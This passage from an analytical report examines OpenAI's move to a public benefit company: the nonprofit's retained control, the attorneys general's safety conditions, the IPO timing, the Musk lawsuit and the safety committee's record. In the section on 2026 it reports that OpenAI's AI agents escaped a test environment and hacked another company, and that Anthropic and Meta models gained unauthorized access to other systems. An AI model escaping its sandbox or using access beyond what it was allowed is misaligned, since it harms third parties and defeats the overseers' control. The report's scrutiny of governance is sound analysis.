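Seetharaman's next story on OpenAI's finances came within two days of the October deal. Wang, Cai and colleagues, a Reuters team that included her and Hu, reported that OpenAI was preparing a public offering that could value it at up to about $1 trillion. The company might file as soon as the second half of 2026 and was considering raising at least $60 billion. They again described the money as a way for Altman to carry out an "ambitious agenda".

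An offering of that size would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, which rests on the Foundation's right to appoint and remove directors. At a $1 trillion valuation, $60 billion of new shares would be 6% of the company and would reduce a 26% stake to a little over 24%, but that right does not shrink with the stake. The pressure on those directors would change, however, because public shareholders can sell their shares as soon as the company announces a safety delay.

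OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to Reuters' *OpenAI files for U.S. IPO after Anthropic* (2026). But in September Altman ruled out an offering that year, citing the work "required for safety and alignment" in an interview covered by Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. It had also lowered its targets for a private funding round because investors had shown less interest than it hoped.

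The October 2025 story gives reason to doubt Altman's explanation that safety was behind the 2027 listing date. Wang and colleagues reported in it that Friar, the chief financial officer, had told associates the company was aiming for a 2027 listing, so she had favored that date almost a year before Altman attributed it to safety. If safety was the reason, his explanation would be good evidence that safety can delay a large financial decision at OpenAI.

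## Why did the nonprofit keep control, and has that protected the safety mission?

Seetharaman was changing employers when OpenAI announced the reversal on May 5, 2025, and she does not appear to have written about it or the talks with the attorneys general that led to it. The Associated Press, Bloomberg and Axios covered the announcement, and both attorneys general later published the terms they had obtained.

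### What the two states could have stopped

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have given up full control of the business for a minority stake, as ProMarket (2025) explained. The new PBC would have run everything, while the nonprofit hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the plan, argues that attorneys general would have had almost no power over OpenAI's business once the charity lost control, because they supervise charities, not PBCs. Only shareholders could then have acted if the company neglected its mission.

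The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could each have taken OpenAI to court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity exists to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so in this case she represented everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. She opened her review on October 9, 2024, two weeks after the first detailed reports of the restructuring plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to make sure that charitable assets in his state went to their intended purpose.

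Former employees and charities urged them to use that power. Fortune named nine former employees who signed a letter in the spring of 2025, including Gretchen Krueger and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left the year before. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the company was founded on the premise that the interests of the public and of shareholders "might diverge significantly" (carried by TribLive). Other critics, more worried about money, told CalMatters (2025) that the conversion could let startups get a charity's tax breaks while planning to become very profitable businesses.

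Musk also wanted California to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported in April 2025 that Bonta's office had refused because it didn't see how the lawsuit served the state's public interest. The office kept negotiating with OpenAI, so Musk's rivalry with Altman does not explain the pressure from California.

### What changed in May 2025

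OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, that the business would still become a PBC, and that it would remove the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many competitors. He and Taylor both said OpenAI kept nonprofit control because they had listened to civic leaders and talked with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office later said more bluntly that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Neither announcement describes what the states would have done if OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to tell how much choice the company had.

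Altman also played down the effect of nonprofit control on fundraising. In *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) quoted him as saying that fundraising would "maybe be easier" for a fully normal company, but that the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. SoftBank paid in full that December, which supports his claim.

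Critics replied that little had changed. In Axios's *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said the announcement kept a status quo that had already failed to uphold the mission. Musk's lawyer called it a "transparent dodge", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control*. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent trust. OpenAI (2025) answered the petition in a letter to Bonta ten days after the reversal, saying that many of the petition's legal arguments failed once the facts were fairly described.

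Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's For-Profit Overhaul Is Far From Being a Done Deal* (2025) also described the revised plan as "effectively preserving" the way OpenAI operated. That understates the change. The nonprofit had managed the business directly, and any profits above the investors' caps belonged to it. Under the revised plan, it would choose the directors of a separate company whose investors' profits would not be capped.

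Axios noted that a future board could in theory dismiss Altman again, but called this extremely unlikely because the board was now "much more tightly under his control". That judgment is plausible, since most of the directors who fired him had left by then, but the story doesn't show that he could win a vote the other directors opposed.

### The conditions of October 2025

Deaths linked to chatbots made the states' ongoing review of the revised plan more urgent. In a joint letter, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to release AI safely, and that they would enforce this, according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. They could treat safety as part of a charity's legal duty only because a charity still controlled the business.

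The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains the attorneys general's conditions in the most detail. The main ones for safety are:

- In safety and security decisions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
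- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer. Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The PBC must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The first condition goes well beyond a PBC's usual duty to balance profit against purpose. Suppose that releasing a model now would earn $1 billion, but its testers want two more months. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the revenue if the decision counts as a safety or security issue. OpenAI has not published definitions of those terms, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions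 where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

OpenAI had already made the committee an independent board committee under Kolter, announcing the change in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) nine days before Seetharaman and her colleagues reported the restructuring. The states ensured that it stayed with the nonprofit and that OpenAI would have to notify Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority.

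Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with the original plan and with what OpenAI had before:

| | Capped-profit company | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two at best | Mission alone in safety and security decisions; no priority elsewhere |
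| State oversight | Extends to the business through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Covers the nonprofit's use of its powers, and the conditions |
| AGI | Nonprofit governs it | No special role for the nonprofit | No role beyond the powers above |

The outcome clearly leaves the nonprofit better off than the December plan would have, but weaker than it was under the old structure. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The Foundation must tell Bonta 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, which gives him time to object in court but no veto.

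Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% when the deal closed. If each share carries one vote, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote together to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. That is unlikely in an ordinary dispute, but conceivable if a director threatened everyone's investment.

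The Foundation has its own financial reason to favor speed, because it receives extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this could bias the safety committee's decisions. Experts told CalMatters, in a report carried by LAist, that the nonprofit was in control in name only and that the for-profit could end up making the decisions.

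### The verdict against Musk

On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had filed it too late. Kenrick Cai and Seetharaman reported in Reuters' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the unanimous jury took less than two hours to decide. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

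The jury found only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. Reuters opened its story with the jury finding OpenAI "not liable" for allegedly straying from its mission and gave the legal ground in the next sentence, so someone who read only the opening could think the jury had cleared OpenAI. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported, though the judge said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

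If the verdict stands, enforcing the mission falls mainly to the two attorneys general. The trial produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in an otherwise critical assessment that September, and added that Kolter had reported no pushback from the company.

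Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but his testimony is specific. In the published accounts of the 2024 launches, the board never held anything back, so two formal delays are a real change. It is unclear when they happened, how long they lasted and what the committee was worried about. One or both may have come before the attorneys general's conditions.

### How the conditions fared in 2026

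The committee faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence showing whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs, or whether it took part in the decisions that led to the incident. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Two months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz reported for Reuters that the company was still trying to establish its full scope, so the committee probably didn't know the full scope either.

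Halting a release could not have prevented this, because the danger arose during testing. But the California memorandum gives the committee authority over how OpenAI develops models and the right to approve the company's safety and security actions, so on paper it could have intervened earlier.

The committee may not have had enough people to supervise the business. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that its members are part-time directors. The coalition found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them with oversight, although it had hired staff for its grantmaking. The nonprofit can correct any shortage, because the memorandum obliges the PBC to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs and gives the nonprofit's board the final say if they disagree.

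The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC still overlap almost entirely. In July the Foundation announced that two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, were joining both boards and praised their record of "disciplined governance". Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The PBC's board decides which of its directors count as independent.

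On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the safety committee. He may observe the PBC board's meetings without a vote. The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and it made the coalition's complaint that there was none out of date. California's condition refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but Delaware's requires only that there be two such directors within a year. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published the month after his appointment, accepted that OpenAI had met the requirement.

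They objected that it had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The other two can't outvote them, but Christiano's seat on the committee may give him more influence than his vote on the full board, because the committee is small and now has at least two members with no duty to the PBC's shareholders.

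*OpenAI Report Card* also faulted OpenAI for dropping safety from the wording of its mission and for dissolving four safety teams in about two years. The change in wording probably matters less than it seems to, because the California memorandum ties the PBC to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Losing the teams would be more serious, because part-time directors depend on employees to find and report problems. However, the critics' count of four teams relies on a careers blog.

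OpenAI has responded by promising more safeguards. It paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. In August 2026 it said it would slow training while it added protections and updated its Preparedness Framework, which it had not revised since April 2025 despite committing to review it every year. It also asked California's governor for stricter rules, including independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* replied that the company's own reforms remain voluntary.

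### Did profit displace safety?

In October 2024 Seetharaman warned that the new structure would bring back the pressure to make money. The plan she described would have ended nonprofit control, but OpenAI abandoned that part, so events since then are an imperfect test of her argument. The pressure did grow, with uncapped returns for investors and preparations for a public offering.

It is harder to show that the pressure displaced safety. The committee's delays and the paused training are evidence that OpenAI sometimes accepts a commercial cost for safety. The July incident shows that its precautions were inadequate, but no public evidence shows that a wish for profit caused the failure. Not For Private Gain noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, in incidents it considered less serious. Neither company has a nonprofit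 parent, but having one did not prevent the worst of these incidents at OpenAI.

Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back may mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much. A delay that made the company lose an important launch or a large investment would be much stronger evidence that the nonprofit can put safety first, but no such delay has become public.
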